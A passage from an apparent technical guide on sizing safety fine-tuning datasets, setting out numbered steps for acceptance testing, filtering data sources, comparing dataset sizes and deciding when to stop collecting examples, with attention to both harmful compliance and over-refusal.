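7. Write at least 150 new harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and release the new model only if it passes the acceptance test against the current one. (Proved for a single error rate with fresh prompts. The limit on over-refusal is judgement.)

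If the 200 examples are meant to fix one failure, the harder problem is testing variants of that failure, as the retests for patched models do.

### A procedure for 5,000 examples

A team with 5,000 examples should first ask whether it needs them all, since it has enough data to find out. The most likely problems with using too many are over-refusal and examples of the wrong kind.

1. Choose w as before, and set aside 1,000 examples. Use 400 to tune settings and keep 600 for acceptance tests. (Judgement. The 600 are enough to detect a fall in harmful compliance from 5% to 3%, but only once.)
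2. Train a model on about 100 examples from each source and compare it with a model trained on no safety data. Drop or filter any source that makes the model less safe. (Measured: random BeaverTails examples would have failed this check in all three models.)
3. Train on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, adding look-alikes in a fixed proportion. Retune the penalty and the stopping point at each size, and repeat the smaller sizes on several random selections. (Proved to prevent a rise only for ridge regression under restrictive conditions. The choice of sizes is judgement.)
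4. Plot harmful compliance, over-refusal and the weighted cost. Choose the smallest size with a cost close to the lowest, within the margin of error. (Judgement, because when two sizes are this close the smaller one usually refuses fewer harmless requests.)
5. At that size, compare random examples with the ones the model finds hardest. If the team can run the model during training, try correcting its own responses token by token as well. (Measured, mostly with one seed.)
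6. Put the winner through the acceptance test. If the team plans five rounds of data collection, use α = 1% and new prompts each time. (Proved.)

The team also needs a rule for when to stop collecting. Another batch is worthwhile if w times the fall in harmful compliance is larger than the rise in over-refusal, with enough left over to pay the writers. One disappointing batch is a poor reason to stop, since the rise could be noise or a temporary peak. The team can check by repeating the run on new selections and by training once on everything it has. If two batches in a row fail and the full dataset is no better, it should collect a different kind of example, such as look-alikes, new formats or failures from recent red teaming, before it collects more of the same. (Judgement.)
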